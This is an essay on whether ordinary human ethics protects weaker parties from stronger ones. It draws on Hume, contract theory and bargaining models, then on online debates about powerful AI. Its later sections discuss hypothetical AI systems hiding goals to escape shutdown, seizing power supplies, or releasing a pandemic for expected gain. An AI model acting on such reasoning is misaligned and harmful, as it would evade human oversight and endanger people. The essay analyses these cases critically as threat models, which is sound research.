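# Whether ordinary human morality secures fair treatment for weaker parties

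## The question and what would count as an answer

People, groups and states differ greatly in how much harm they can do to one another. Much of moral and political philosophy is about what keeps the stronger side from abusing the weaker. Morality is one possible restraint. Most people dislike cruelty, feel guilty when they cheat someone, and grew up with rules against theft and violence. But they also know that someone might punish them, and they often need the people they could exploit. These restraints usually operate together, so it is hard to tell how much good behaviour comes from morality. The question is whether agents with the morals of an average person treat weaker individuals and groups fairly when they could harm them, expect no penalty, and have only morality to restrain them.

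Arguments about artificial intelligence have revived the question. Some developers hope to give AI systems human-like values, and some observers expect a few people to command very powerful systems. Either way, an agent with roughly human morals could end up with far more power than everyone else. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *is the ethics of interaction with primitive peoples already*, presents the hopeful case. Its author observes that most "civilised" peoples have apparently given up practices such as confiscating land in Algeria, and now condemn colonialism. Would an artificial general intelligence (a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work) with the same ethics be unlikely to disempower humanity, and is such ethics stable?

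### An exchange from October 2023

A short argument on the EA Forum, an effective altruism site, shows where the disagreement lies. On 13 October 2023, Barnett (2020) listed his reasons for being less worried than most of the forum about human extinction from AI, mostly without defending them. The list appeared in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he began that year. One reason was that AI systems don't need perfect values, because people don't have them either. He said that people are mostly selfish, lie a lot and are often cruel, yet the world gets by. He thought this held even across huge gaps in power, since some groups have almost no power compared with the United States and survive even though Americans do not particularly care about them.

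Siebe Rozendal, another forum member, replied the next day that survival was the wrong test and that serious harm or exploitation would be a better one. Rozendal asked for a case where one individual has a decisive advantage over another and very little risk of punishment, yet the weaker one is not in serious danger. The only examples of such an advantage that Rozendal could think of were dictators, slaveholders and husbands in highly patriarchal societies, whose power put others in danger. The American example did not persuade Rozendal, who argued that the United States can no longer occupy countries successfully and probably gets more out of trade and soft economic exploitation than it would out of force. Rozendal added that when technology opened wider gaps in power, the result was colonialism.

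Barnett responded by asking why anyone should assume a low risk of punishment, given that social norms would probably bind AI systems too. That reply is about AI and does not supply the case Rozendal asked for.

Earlier that day, a commenter called RobertM had argued that violence and expropriation are fairly limited among humans because even people who care little about others lack the power to take everything by force. RobertM also would not be surprised if many people alive today made a terrible future when given superhuman intelligence and power. Barnett agreed, writing that he would be "pretty worried" if a random human or a small random group became gods. His optimism depended on a forecast that millions of AI systems will gain power gradually and no single one will be able to take over. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether anyone will ever have the power to do as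 they like, and much less about what an ordinary person would do with it.

Rozendal's list of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Dictators are a poor sample of average people, since winning and keeping power tends to take unusual ruthlessness. Husbands in patriarchal societies are a much better sample, because most men in those societies became husbands. Abuse is also more likely to be remembered and recorded than decent treatment. A slaveholder leaves ledgers and court cases, while a carer who spends an hour alone with a patient who cannot speak, and does nothing wrong, leaves no record. To answer the question properly, one would want cases in which fairly ordinary people gained power, and a count that includes the times they did not abuse it.

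### Surviving, being spared and having a claim

Barnett and Rozendal were also applying different standards. In an imaginary valley, farmers grow grain and a well-armed band controls the only road. The farmers survive if the band leaves them alive. They receive humane treatment if the band also spares them cruelty and great suffering, for example by not beating them and by handing back some grain in a bad winter. Humane treatment is a kindness that the band can withdraw. Fair treatment means that the band respects the farmers' entitlement to their lives, their liberty, their property and a share of whatever the two sides produce together. The band has to buy any grain it wants, and a farmer has the right to refuse to sell.

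A slave with a gentle owner may have a tolerable life, so humane treatment can exist without any fairness. Less commonly, treatment can be fair but not humane, as when a neighbour respects every claim a poor family has and still lets them go cold. Most of the argument, however, concerns the difference between being spared harm and having a claim to fair treatment.

An outcome that economists call optimal can still be unfair to the weaker party. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) treats justice as a convention that helps people predict how others will respond to their actions, and it explains how such shared beliefs can sustain an optimal outcome. It cautions that "optimal" here has only Pareto's meaning, which is that nobody can become better off unless somebody else becomes worse off. A valley where one group owns all the grain and the farmers barely eat can pass that test, because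 any grain returned to the farmers would come out of the group's store.

Ensuring fair treatment requires more than providing it most of the time. Suppose the chance that the band turns on the farmers is 1% in any given year. Most people would call that band decent. But if the years are independent, the farmers' chance of getting through fifty years unharmed is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. Over a century it is about 37%, and some of the farmers' losses would be permanent. The same arithmetic applies to a person who meets a hundred stronger people once each.

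The farmers have a further complaint, whether or not the chiefs ever mistreat them. Political philosophers call it domination when one party has the power to interfere with another at will, even if it never uses that power. Farmers who live in peace for the whole century only because each chief happened to be kind have been under domination throughout.

A sensible reading of "ensure" is that fair treatment should hold up when the stronger side is in a bad mood, when the temptation grows, and when somebody else takes over. The LessWrong author's worry about stability also matters here, because morality does little to ensure fair treatment if people condemn conquest in one generation and excuse it in the next. Demanding a perfect guarantee would be silly, since no police force or constitution provides one, and a test that everything fails can't show whether morality does worse than the alternatives.

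### Whose ethics, and how much power

A stronger party is an individual or group that can harm another, the weaker party, far more than the weaker party can harm it. The stronger party has impunity when it expects no penalty for harming the weaker party, even if it is mistaken. A thief who wrongly believes that nobody is watching acts with impunity until arrested. Power is secure only if its holder also has no fear of losing it. Many dictators have impunity without secure power, because they fear their own generals but no court.

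Average human ethics means the moral motives and habits of a typical person, as opposed to a saint or a sadist. The definition includes habits because what people profess and what they do can differ. Another argument in the same forum thread, in February 2024, was about how large that gap is. Barnett predicted that AI systems, if developers manage to align them at all, will serve the mostly selfish preferences that people show in their spending. He gave the example of meat. People might decide after long reflection that hurting animals is wrong, but few feel any pressure to reflect, and they go on eating meat. Michael St Jules replied that this overstated the gap, because most people see nothing wrong with eating meat, and because moral opinion does affect what people do, through boycotts, laws and company policies.

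Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, guessed from the behaviour of billionaires that very rich people might spend about 10% of their income altruistically. Barnett did not find that very reassuring, because the selfish 90% can do harm that the other 10% may not make up for. Neither of them had measured anything, but the point about harm matters because the weaker party has to live with everything the stronger party does, including what it does selfishly.

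Accountability means that someone can learn what a power-holder did, demand reasons for it and impose a penalty. If a newspaper exposes a governor but nobody can dismiss the governor, the public has information without accountability.

### A small model

Three things can restrain a stronger party. It may have a conscience, it may need the weaker party's cooperation, and it may expect a penalty. A simple inequality shows how they combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. The stronger party takes what it wants when

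g + b > pF + d + c

Here g is the stronger party's gain from taking, and b is any pleasure it gets from dominating the weaker one. On the right, p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size, d is what the stronger party loses when the weaker one stops cooperating, and c is the guilt the stronger party feels.

Suppose the grain in the valley is worth 10 to the band, which gets no pleasure from bullying, so g = 10 and b = 0. A kingdom downriver punishes robbery about half the time, and the band loses 12 when punished, so p = 0.5 and F = 12. Robbed farmers would plant less next year, a loss of 3 to the band. Conscience adds 2. The restraints total 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, which is more than 10, so the band leaves the grain alone, and a visitor would probably conclude that these are decent people.

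Now the kingdom collapses. The remaining restraints come to 5, so the band takes the grain, though its conscience has not changed. The band would also take the grain if the kingdom survived but the chance of a penalty fell below 5 in 12, or about 42%. If the king's patrols became slightly less regular and the chance fell to 40%, the restraints would sum to 9.8 and the farmers would lose their harvest.

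Conscience can also be enough. Suppose that the band no longer needs the farmers either, so that c = 2 is all that is left, but the gain has fallen to 1. The band still does not take. If it then acquires a taste for domination and b rises to 4, the left side is 5 and conscience fails again. (Had the band still needed the farmers, the two sides would have tied at 5.)

One objection is that conscience does not work like a price. Most people would not kill a neighbour for any sum they are likely to be offered, and giving that refusal a value of 2, or of 2,000, misdescribes it. I think the objection is right about killing, and it suggests that c in the model should depend on the act. It may be enormous for murder, smaller for seizing a field, and close to zero for paying a worker less than the work is worth, particularly when everyone else pays the same. If so, average human ethics could do well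 by the standard of survival but badly by that of fairness.

The penalty term depends on what people expect others to do. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* gives the example of a speed limit, which drivers obey for fear of the traffic police, and which the police enforce for fear of being punished themselves if they don't. If enough people stop expecting enforcement, p can fall towards zero even though the written law stays the same. A party that controls those expectations can therefore give itself impunity.

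As the visitor's mistake in the valley shows, we can learn very little about c from good behaviour when penalties and mutual need are also present. To learn how strong conscience is, we have to find or build situations where the other restraints are close to zero. Economists built one called the dictator game. One participant receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to a second participant, who has to accept the decision.

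There are three competing views about what protects the weaker party. The first is that justice needs rough equality of power, where each side can make the other regret mistreating it. The weaker party must itself be able to punish the stronger one or withhold something it needs. The second is that goodwill and social norms are enough, because ordinary people mostly do not want to harm others and keep their habits when they gain power. The third is that only accountability secures fair treatment. On this view, the weaker party can stay weak as long as someone else can find out what the stronger party did and penalize it.

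## The view that justice needs rough equality of power

The idea that justice exists only between parties of roughly equal power is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from about 375 BC. In it, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and argues that before long both would be stealing and killing. On his account, justice began as a compromise. People most want to wrong others with impunity and most fear being wronged with no means of revenge. Since few can get away with wronging others, they settle for a pact against wrongdoing, which anyone strong enough to do wrong safely would be mad to join. Glaucon doesn't accept this account, but states it as forcefully as he can so that Socrates will refute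 it. Socrates spends much of the dialogue arguing that injustice ruins the wrongdoer's own soul, though even if he is right, this protects weaker people only from those who know it.

In 416 BC Athens landed troops on Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta, and demanded that it submit and pay tribute. In the historian Thucydides' version of the talks, the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss right and wrong. They say that justice is a question for sides that can put equal pressure on each other, and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. The Melians answer that Athens should want to preserve fair dealing, since Athens would need fair treatment itself if its empire fell. The envoys reply that they will take that risk, and that sparing Melos would make Athens look weak to its subjects. Melos refused to submit, and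 after a siege the Athenians killed the men they captured and sold the women and children as slaves. Thucydides was not there and composed the speeches himself, so the dialogue is better evidence that Greeks knew the argument than of what motivated the envoys.

Glaucon's story is a prediction about what people will do when nobody can punish them. RobertM made the same kind of prediction on the EA Forum. The Athenian envoys also denied that they owed Melos justice at all, which is a separate claim. A person can accept either the prediction or the denial without the other. For example, someone who thinks Athens wronged Melos terribly can still expect the next strong city to do the same.

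### Hume's powerless creatures

The best-known argument about what the strong owe the weak comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He claims that rules of justice, mostly rules about property and promises, exist only because they are useful. He tests this claim by imagining conditions in which such rules would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would claim goods as property, just as nobody owns the air. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, promises and property boundaries would have no purpose. At the other extreme, shipwreck survivors may seize whatever will save them, and a decent man among ruffians may take up any sword he finds, whoever owns it. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, but not desperately so, and people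 favour themselves and their friends but can see what they would gain from rules.

Hume then removes one more condition, people's ability to hurt each other. He imagines a species living among us that is rational but so much weaker, in body and mind, that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us. They would hold their possessions only by our permission, and our compassion would be the only check on us. Hume wouldn't call this a society, because a society needs some degree of equality. As in the other cases, he leaves justice out because it would be useless. The strong would never suffer any inconvenience from using a power this secure.

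Gentle usage is therefore humane treatment without fair treatment, and the creatures live under domination.

The argument depends on what Hume means by "useless", since property rights would be extremely useful to the creatures themselves. He may mean that the rights would be useless to the strong, who would have to respect them. But that assumes that only the advantage of the strong counts, which an opponent has no reason to grant. Or he may mean that nothing would make the strong keep to the rules, which is a prediction about behaviour and needs evidence.

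He offers three examples. Animals, he says, are plainly in this situation with regard to human beings. He is more careful about Native Americans. Their European conquerors, he says, were so superior that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the position of the lords, and they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that Hume thought the Europeans overestimated their superiority. But the rest of the remark is awkward for him, because in his clearest human case of a stronger party that believed itself beyond retaliation, the compassion he counted on as the last check did not restrain them.

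Hume's third example is women. In many nations, he writes, men have reduced women to something like slavery and left them unable to own property, and men acting together have the bodily force to maintain this. But he thinks women commonly break up this alliance through charm and persuasion, and so come to share men's rights. That was optimistic in 1751, when English common law gave a husband control of most of what his wife owned. Still, his explanation fits the equality view well, because women gain rights by gaining influence over men, without men having to recognize a duty. Hume thinks justice generally spreads in this way, from single families to groups of families and then to separate societies, as each finds dealings with the others useful.

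Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that the case of women led Hume to add the condition about power. His earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. She also objects that rules can cover those who did not make them. Children have no part in making laws, yet adults can agree on laws that give children rights. On her charitable reading, Hume means only that the weak cannot depend on the rules of the strong to protect them. Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, goes a little further in Hume's defence. The strong may assign rights or property to weaker creatures, but the creatures cannot claim them, so one of the strong would have to complain on their behalf when somebody violated those rights. Laws against cruelty to animals work like this. A dog cannot sue, so the law protects it only if some people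 care enough to report and prosecute others.

Readers also disagree about whether the argument applies between human beings. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports Simon Hope's view that Hume wrote "species" on purpose, because people depend on each other too much for any of them to be so far above the rest. That would make the doctrine harmless for as long as the dependence lasts. Zagorac also reports Brian Barry's less comforting comment that human beings might one day meet a species with far more advanced technology, and would then be the creatures without rights.

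### Bargaining from unequal positions

Another version of the view derives justice from agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that philosophers in this tradition assume people are mainly self-interested and ask which rules such people would accept. They would accept some rules from fear of a penalty, since others could prey on them, and from need, since everyone can gain from cooperation, but not from conscience.

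The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who began the tradition with *Leviathan* (1651), thought that people without a government would live in constant danger and would therefore hand over their right to defend themselves to a sovereign. This argument works only if everyone is in danger. Hobbes believed that everyone was, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting or with the help of others. He wrote that God has the right to rule because of irresistible power, and he also accepted that a human being with such power would have had no reason to give up ruling.

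David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, built the most complete modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. But each party to a deal usually does best by cheating while the other keeps its word, and since both can see this, neither cooperates. Gauthier argued that people should become the kind of person who keeps fair agreements with others of the same kind, because they will then get offers that a known cheat never gets. He treated the question of which agreements are fair as a problem about bargaining.

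The usual tool for such problems is a rule that the American mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Suppose that the armed band and the farmers of the imaginary valley can produce 100 sacks of grain together, with the band guarding the fields and the farmers working them. Each side has a fallback, which is what it ends up with if they make no deal. Call the band's fallback a and the farmers' fallback b. If the band gets x sacks, the farmers get 100 − x, and Nash's rule picks the x that makes the product

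(x − a)(100 − x − b)

as large as possible. This happens when both sides gain the same amount over their fallbacks, so x = (100 + a − b)/2.

| Band's fallback | Farmers' fallback | Band gets | Farmers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | −40 | 70 | 30 |
| −40 | −40 | 50 | 50 |

If the two sides have equal fallbacks, they split the grain evenly. A band that can get 60 sacks without the farmers keeps those 60 and half of the remaining 40. If it can get all 100 without them, perhaps because it has found other labourers, the farmers have nothing to bargain with and get nothing. The band's share changes from row to row in the table because its fallback changes, not because anyone has become greedier.

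The last two rows add threats. If the band can burn winter stores worth 40 sacks, the farmers lose 40 sacks when a deal fails, and the band's share rises from 50 to 70 even if it never carries out the threat. If the farmers can do equal damage in return, the split goes back to 50/50. So rough equality of power requires the farmers to be able to walk away or hit back about as well as the band can, but not to be equally strong. The political philosopher John Rawls criticized agreements without this protection with a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, "to each according to his threat advantage".

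Gauthier used a different rule, but it gives the same answers for dividing a sum like this one. Each side's concession is measured as a proportion of the most it could have gained, and the larger of the two proportions should be as small as possible. In the second row, each side could gain at most 40 above its fallback. At 80 and 20, each gives up 20, or half. In 2013 Gauthier replaced this rule with one that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, which also gives 80 and 20.

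But he did not want robbers to profit from robbery, so he added a condition, modelled on one from the philosopher John Locke, that nobody may enter the bargaining having bettered themselves by making others worse off. If the band would get its fallback of 60 by stealing grain from the farmers, the condition resets it to 0 and the split becomes 50/50. If the band would get the 60 by hunting in empty forest, the fallback and the 80/20 split stand. *Right Constraints?*, Lehning's study of Gauthier, notes that the bargaining would pass any unfairness in the initial position on to the outcome.

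Gauthier's reason for the band to accept the condition is that people forced into a deal have no motive to keep it, so a stable agreement must start without coercion. That is a good reason if the band expects to lose its weapons or needs willing work, but a poor one if it can go on forcing the farmers for as long as it likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that even if the condition undid every past act of domination, differences in natural ability would make new domination possible.

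On this view, a party that can neither benefit nor harm the others has no part in the agreement. Gauthier accepted this, and wrote that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities lie outside a morality founded on mutual benefit. The strong may well have an agreement among themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts how Carole Pateman and Charles Mills have used contract theory to explain oppression. Pateman describes patriarchy as an implicit contract among men, and Mills describes white supremacy as one among white people. In both accounts, the members treat each other as parties whose interests matter and exploit everyone else.

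### Fairness among people who can choose their partners

Nobody ever signed the contracts that these philosophers describe, yet people in many societies behave roughly as if they had. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, explain this by natural selection. They argue that early humans competed to be chosen as partners in hunting, sharing food and other joint work. Those who offered less than others found themselves left out, and those who offered more let their partners exploit them, so the best strategy was to share costs and benefits equally. Over many generations this produced a real sense of fairness, as opposed to a habit of calculating. (A person with such a sense wants to be fair, even though selection favoured the trait because it paid.)

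Baumard and colleagues draw part of their evidence from recent hunter-gatherers. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, people involved in a dispute often just leave, because moving camp is so easy. A Chenchu man in India who has quarrelled with his group can usually join one of two or three others, but if he is notorious for bad behaviour, they may all refuse to keep him. Baumard and colleagues also cite a study in which 122 secondary school students played a dictator game and then guessed how generous their classmates had been. The students did better than chance, and judged friends more accurately than other classmates. This gives some support to Gauthier's hope that people can tell who is trustworthy, at least among those who know each other well. However, recent foragers are only a rough guide to life tens of thousands of years ago, and Baumard and colleagues say only that the observations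 strongly suggest this kind of selection.

Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, used a model to test whether being able to choose partners protects the weak as well as equals. Simulated individuals meet at random, and one proposes how to divide a benefit. The other can accept or look for someone else. In the main simulations, strong individuals always make the proposal when they meet weak ones, and they begin by offering them nothing. Individuals inherit both the offers they make and the lowest offers they will accept, and those who collect more benefits leave more offspring. Offers to the weak rise over the generations to nearly half when finding a new partner is quick compared with the time partners spend together, but remain very low when it is slow.

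A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let x be the proportion of weak individuals in the population, and let G be what a weak individual can expect from a meeting when the benefit is worth 1. Refusing an offer means waiting, which reduces the value of the next meeting to δG. Here δ is close to 1 when waiting costs almost nothing, and 0 when refusal leaves the weak individual with nothing. A strong partner offers δG, the least that the weak one will accept. Two weak partners take turns at being the proposer by chance, so each gets ½ on average. Therefore

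G = x/2 + (1 − x)δG

and the strong partner's offer is

δG = δx / (2(1 − δ(1 − x))).

If half the population is weak, the offer is 41% of the benefit when δ is 0.9, 17% when δ is 0.5, and nothing when δ is 0. If only 5% are weak, the offer is 42% when δ is 0.99 but 16% when δ is 0.9. The weak do well because they can wait to be paired with each other. Debove and colleagues found near-equal division in their simulations with as few as 5% weak individuals, and in populations as small as 50, provided that individuals lost little by changing partners.

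The model predicts that a weaker party with no alternative gets almost nothing. Debove and colleagues acknowledge that fairness could not evolve if the strong could force the weak to deal with them. They think this would rarely have been worth the trouble, because the strong would have had to spend most of their time on guard. That is plausible for one person acting alone, but a party that owns the land or runs the prisons can close off the alternatives with much less effort. Debove and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of changing partners might help explain despotism and slavery in farming and herding societies, but they call the link speculative.

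In a later model, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) found that partner choice favours dividing benefits in proportion to each side's contribution. By that standard, a party that adds nothing to the joint product would get no share, even from a fair partner.

This gives less support to the equality view than it seems to, because the models explain how the sense of fairness arose but not when it stops influencing behaviour. If that sense is fixed, people may share with a helpless stranger today because their ancestors needed a good reputation. If it adjusts to signs that the other side has no alternative, the same people will offer less. Debove and colleagues raise the second possibility only hypothetically. Evolutionary theory alone can't settle which is true.

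### Owing justice to the powerless

Many philosophers reject the equality view as an account of what the strong owe the weak. Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people normally think justice matters most where power is most unequal. A prisoner with no lawyer and no friends can't make the guards regret anything, yet most people would call it unjust, not merely unkind, if the guards stole the prisoner's food. Hume can reply that he uses "justice" for a particular set of useful conventions. But that is a narrow meaning of the word, and the prisoner still has a claim against the guards, even if it goes by another name.

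Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories based on mutual advantage are wrong from the start about who takes part. People with severe disabilities may never contribute as much as their care requires, and animals cannot make agreements at all. She holds that both have a claim to a decent life because of their dignity and needs, whatever they can offer in return. She also argues that people live together partly because they care about justice and each other, not only for advantage.

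The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three attempts by contractarians to reach similar conclusions without giving up the bargain. Lawrence Becker argues that most disabled people can contribute if society adapts to them, and that self-interested people would buy insurance to cover everyone else. But people who know they are healthy have little reason to pay the same premium as those who already need care. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who depend on others can contribute trust, which makes cooperation easier for everyone. Andrew Cohen's proposal covers animals. Suppose Bob will make a deal with Jane only if she recognises duties to his dog. She agrees, and the dog acquires moral standing because Bob wants it to and Jane wants something from Bob. If Bob loses interest in the dog, or Jane no longer needs Bob, the dog's standing no longer has a basis.

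Barry and Nussbaum have the stronger argument about what the strong owe the weak. It is hard to believe that people lose the right not to be robbed once robbing them becomes safe. But this argument does not refute the prediction about how the strong will behave. A theory that grants the weak full rights protects them only if the strong believe it and act on it, or if someone forces them to comply. The Athenian envoys at Melos could have agreed with Nussbaum and still demanded surrender, because they thought their subjects would see leniency as weakness.

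### How much protection humanity gives

Defenders of Hume often reply that morality still protects the weak where justice does not, since humanity forbids cruelty. Zagorac concludes that this protection is better than nothing but not enough. Part of the problem is that sympathy weakens with distance. Hume thought that people could sympathise with any creature that feels, but that a small favour to a friend moves them more than a great benefit to a distant country. People can also feel sympathy without acting on it. In Hume's account, helping strangers is admirable, but pitying them and doing nothing is usually not a vice. He does recognise some duties of kindness, such as those of parents to their children and of the rich to the poor, but he mostly leaves the strong to decide how much to do.

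Zagorac also points out that gentle usage leaves the inequality as it was. Under gentle usage, the strong are considerate within the existing arrangement and help the weak where their interests don't conflict. However gently the band treated the farmers in the valley, the farmers would still have no say over who controls the road.

People who sincerely want to help others can still override their wishes. Zagorac discusses a thought experiment by Michael Ridge in which the crew of an advanced spaceship find a planet on the brink of ecological disaster. Its inhabitants understand the danger and know that life on another planet would be no worse, but they refuse to leave. The crew move them by force, for their own good. This is humane and arguably very generous, but it is not fair treatment as defined here, because once the crew disagreed with the inhabitants, they gave no weight to the inhabitants'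 claim to decide about their own lives.

Hume's wider theory gives a reason to doubt the equality view as a prediction. As Taylor explains, in the *Treatise* parents and politicians teach respect for justice, and children learn it so early that it becomes part of their character. Hume does not think people work out the usefulness of justice again each time they could steal. People trained in this way among their equals may go on respecting the property of someone who cannot fight back, even though it no longer benefits them. The Europeans in Hume's own example had some such training, and it did not restrain them in the Americas. But they had a continent to gain, so their conduct is weak evidence of how they would have behaved when the temptation was small.

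## The view that goodwill and social norms are enough

Matthew Barnett and Seth Herd, who both write about the future of AI, think very powerful agents would mostly treat weaker ones well, even if the weaker ones could not retaliate. Barnett expects norms and laws to keep punishing the powerful, so that the expected penalty, pF, stays well above zero in the inequality for the band and the farmers. Herd is willing to suppose that the penalty disappears and that the strong no longer need the weak. But he thinks the gain from taking, g, would also shrink to almost nothing, so the modest conscience most people have would be enough.

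### Why Barnett rejects impunity

Barnett questioned Rozendal's assumption that the risk of punishment is low, arguing that norms and laws can bind people who are far stronger than their victims. A billionaire could afford to have a poor neighbour killed but would still have to fear the police. Barnett expects AI systems to be in a similar position, since each would be one among millions. He compares them with genetically engineered people, who might become cleverer than everyone else but would, he thinks, mostly work within existing institutions instead of overthrowing the government.

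In an exchange with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Barnett argues that such norms grow out of incentives. Where theft is illegal and people need jobs to earn money, most people do best by being useful to others, and even psychopaths usually gain nothing by hurting anyone. People learn this and come to see violence and theft as wrong, not just unprofitable. Barnett suspects they develop this belief because it makes them easier to trust. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong is a safer guest than someone who has only worked out that they wouldn't gain from it. People also keep the belief after the incentive is gone, which is why they don't turn on each other as soon as a penalty disappears.

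But it may not outlast the incentive for long. Barnett says that people who live under different conditions for long enough will adopt different principles. If slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, he thinks, most people would come to believe that hurting animals is wrong, and few believe it now because slaughter is legal and accepted. On this account, conscience is a slow copy of past incentives. Suppose the band's conscience is worth 8 when the kingdom collapses, the grain is worth 5, and conscience loses a quarter of its strength every decade. After ten years it is down to 6 and the farmers are still safe. After twenty it is 4.5, and they lose their grain. (Barnett gives no rate, and real moral change is surely less regular.)

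Byrnes thinks this leaves out something innate. Using a bookmark is usually a good idea, but nobody feels guilty about doing without one when a book is too fragile. Usefulness alone therefore can't turn a habit into a moral rule. Byrnes proposes that evolution gave most people a strong drive to act in ways that people they admire would approve of. Conscience would then be sturdier than in Barnett's account, because it would not need steady rewards. But this drive could support almost any rule. Byrnes says that someone whose admired friends think genocide is awesome will probably agree with them. A ruling group whose members admire only each other could keep its own norms faithfully and still give outsiders nothing, much as in the contracts that Pateman and Mills describe.

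Barnett's optimism depends mainly on incentives, and he doesn't claim that people are very kind to strangers either. He thinks most people who oppose a distant genocide sincerely care about the victims, but that few would give up much to stop it.

### Trade, law and their limits

One way to improve those incentives is to give the other side something to lose. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts if they come to demand such rights. An AI that its owners can shut down at any moment has good reason to hide its goals and try to escape. With legal rights, it could pursue those goals openly. Barnett's example is an AI about as capable as a person that cares only about having more paperclips. If it steals them, someone may imprison it or switch it off, and then it gets none, so it does better by earning money and buying them.

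In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) develop this idea with game theory. They argue that under present law, people and advanced AI systems would each do best by striking first, although both would be better off at peace. A treaty would not help, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. Small contracts could work better, because an attack would end the gains from future trades. For example, people might trade computing power for a cancer cure and then make another deal.

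An example with invented numbers shows how trade can restrain the stronger side. Suppose attacking would bring it 60 at once, while keeping the peace brings 5 a year from trade, and it values each year's gains 5% less than the previous year's. The trade is worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100, so the stronger side keeps the peace. If the weaker side has less to offer and trade brings only 2 a year, the trade is worth 40 and the stronger side attacks.

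Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that is better than people at everything and wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it might still pay people to look after its servers, because people don't run on chips and every chip it frees can look for primes. If it is short of energy, it has a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, because they use energy too. In the valley, a band that farmed better than the farmers might likewise still hire them if its own time was scarce, but it would clear them off if land was scarce. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights to property and contract "will do little good" once people have no such advantage left. Their argument therefore relies on the AI needing people, and it no longer covers people at about the point where Gauthier's bargain would leave them out.

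Byrnes raised a different problem in the comments on Barnett's post. Whatever the law forbids, some agents will gain by secretly breaking it. Byrnes imagines an AI whose human partners are managing a contract badly, so that it could expect to double its wealth if they fell ill and died. It could release a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. Even if it would lose everything when caught, the 60% chance of doubling its wealth makes its expected wealth 1.2 times what it has now, so it releases the pandemic.

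Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because they fail to reach a bargain, not simply because they want different things. Byrnes replied that a bargain can be extortion. As the weak have less to offer and less power to resist, their deal gets worse, until the strong offer them a painless death in return for not fighting. Even that deal is better for both sides than a war. This is an extreme case of the bargaining between the band and the farmers.

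Barnett answered that people who no longer matter much to the economy are rarely in anyone's way, and he compared them with present-day hunter-gatherers. He also suggested that AI systems might want a norm of protecting less capable agents because newer systems will one day surpass them, just as people protect the old partly because they expect to grow old. The Melians made a similar argument to the Athenians. This argument may persuade a party that expects to decline, but it gives no reason to one whose power is secure. The comparison with hunter-gatherers is weaker, because a group can be harmless and still live on land that someone else wants.

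Barnett's case for norms is a reasonable reply to a forecast of disaster, but it doesn't answer Rozendal's question. Rozendal asked how the weak fare when others can mistreat them with impunity, while Barnett argues about whether anyone will have that impunity. On Rozendal's question, Barnett warned that never punishing shoplifters would impose large costs on society, which makes sense only if he expects a fair number of people to steal. His position also depends on someone being strong enough to punish the strongest party, so it is close to the view that only accountability secures fair treatment.

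### Herd's case for secure power

Herd's view does not depend on anyone doing the punishing. He set it out in a 2026 LessWrong debate with the member cousin_it about how risky it would be if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. They exchanged drafts for about ten rounds, each strengthening his statement in response to the other's, and published while they still disagreed. Both would prefer that nobody build an obedient superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person).

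Herd begins with the claim that most people are "basically good", meaning only that they wish others more good than ill. He thinks this is true even of most people classed as psychopaths. In the discussion afterwards, he guessed that less than 1% of humanity is plainly sadistic towards most others, though he accepts that malevolent people are more common among the powerful.

He then argues that the cruelty of past rulers mostly had causes that a superintelligence would remove. Many monarchs knew that if they lost power, their enemies might torture and kill them and their families. Others wanted wealth that they could get only by exploiting their subjects, which is how Herd explains Russian serfdom. Bad information also did damage, as when a Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he severely reduced later output.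 A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would need nobody's labour, and could get an honest answer to any question.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% if one person controls a superintelligence and keeps that power for as long as they want. He puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1–10%, mainly because the ruler might be a truly horrible person. He says he is very uncertain about these numbers, has found almost no other close analysis of the question, and considers it all too uncertain to bet the future on. In his view, the early years could still be bad. He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one ruler, because one member's cruelty would have less effect. He favours concentrated power only as perhaps the least bad option, because he is even more afraid of a world where many people can use AI to invent new weapons.

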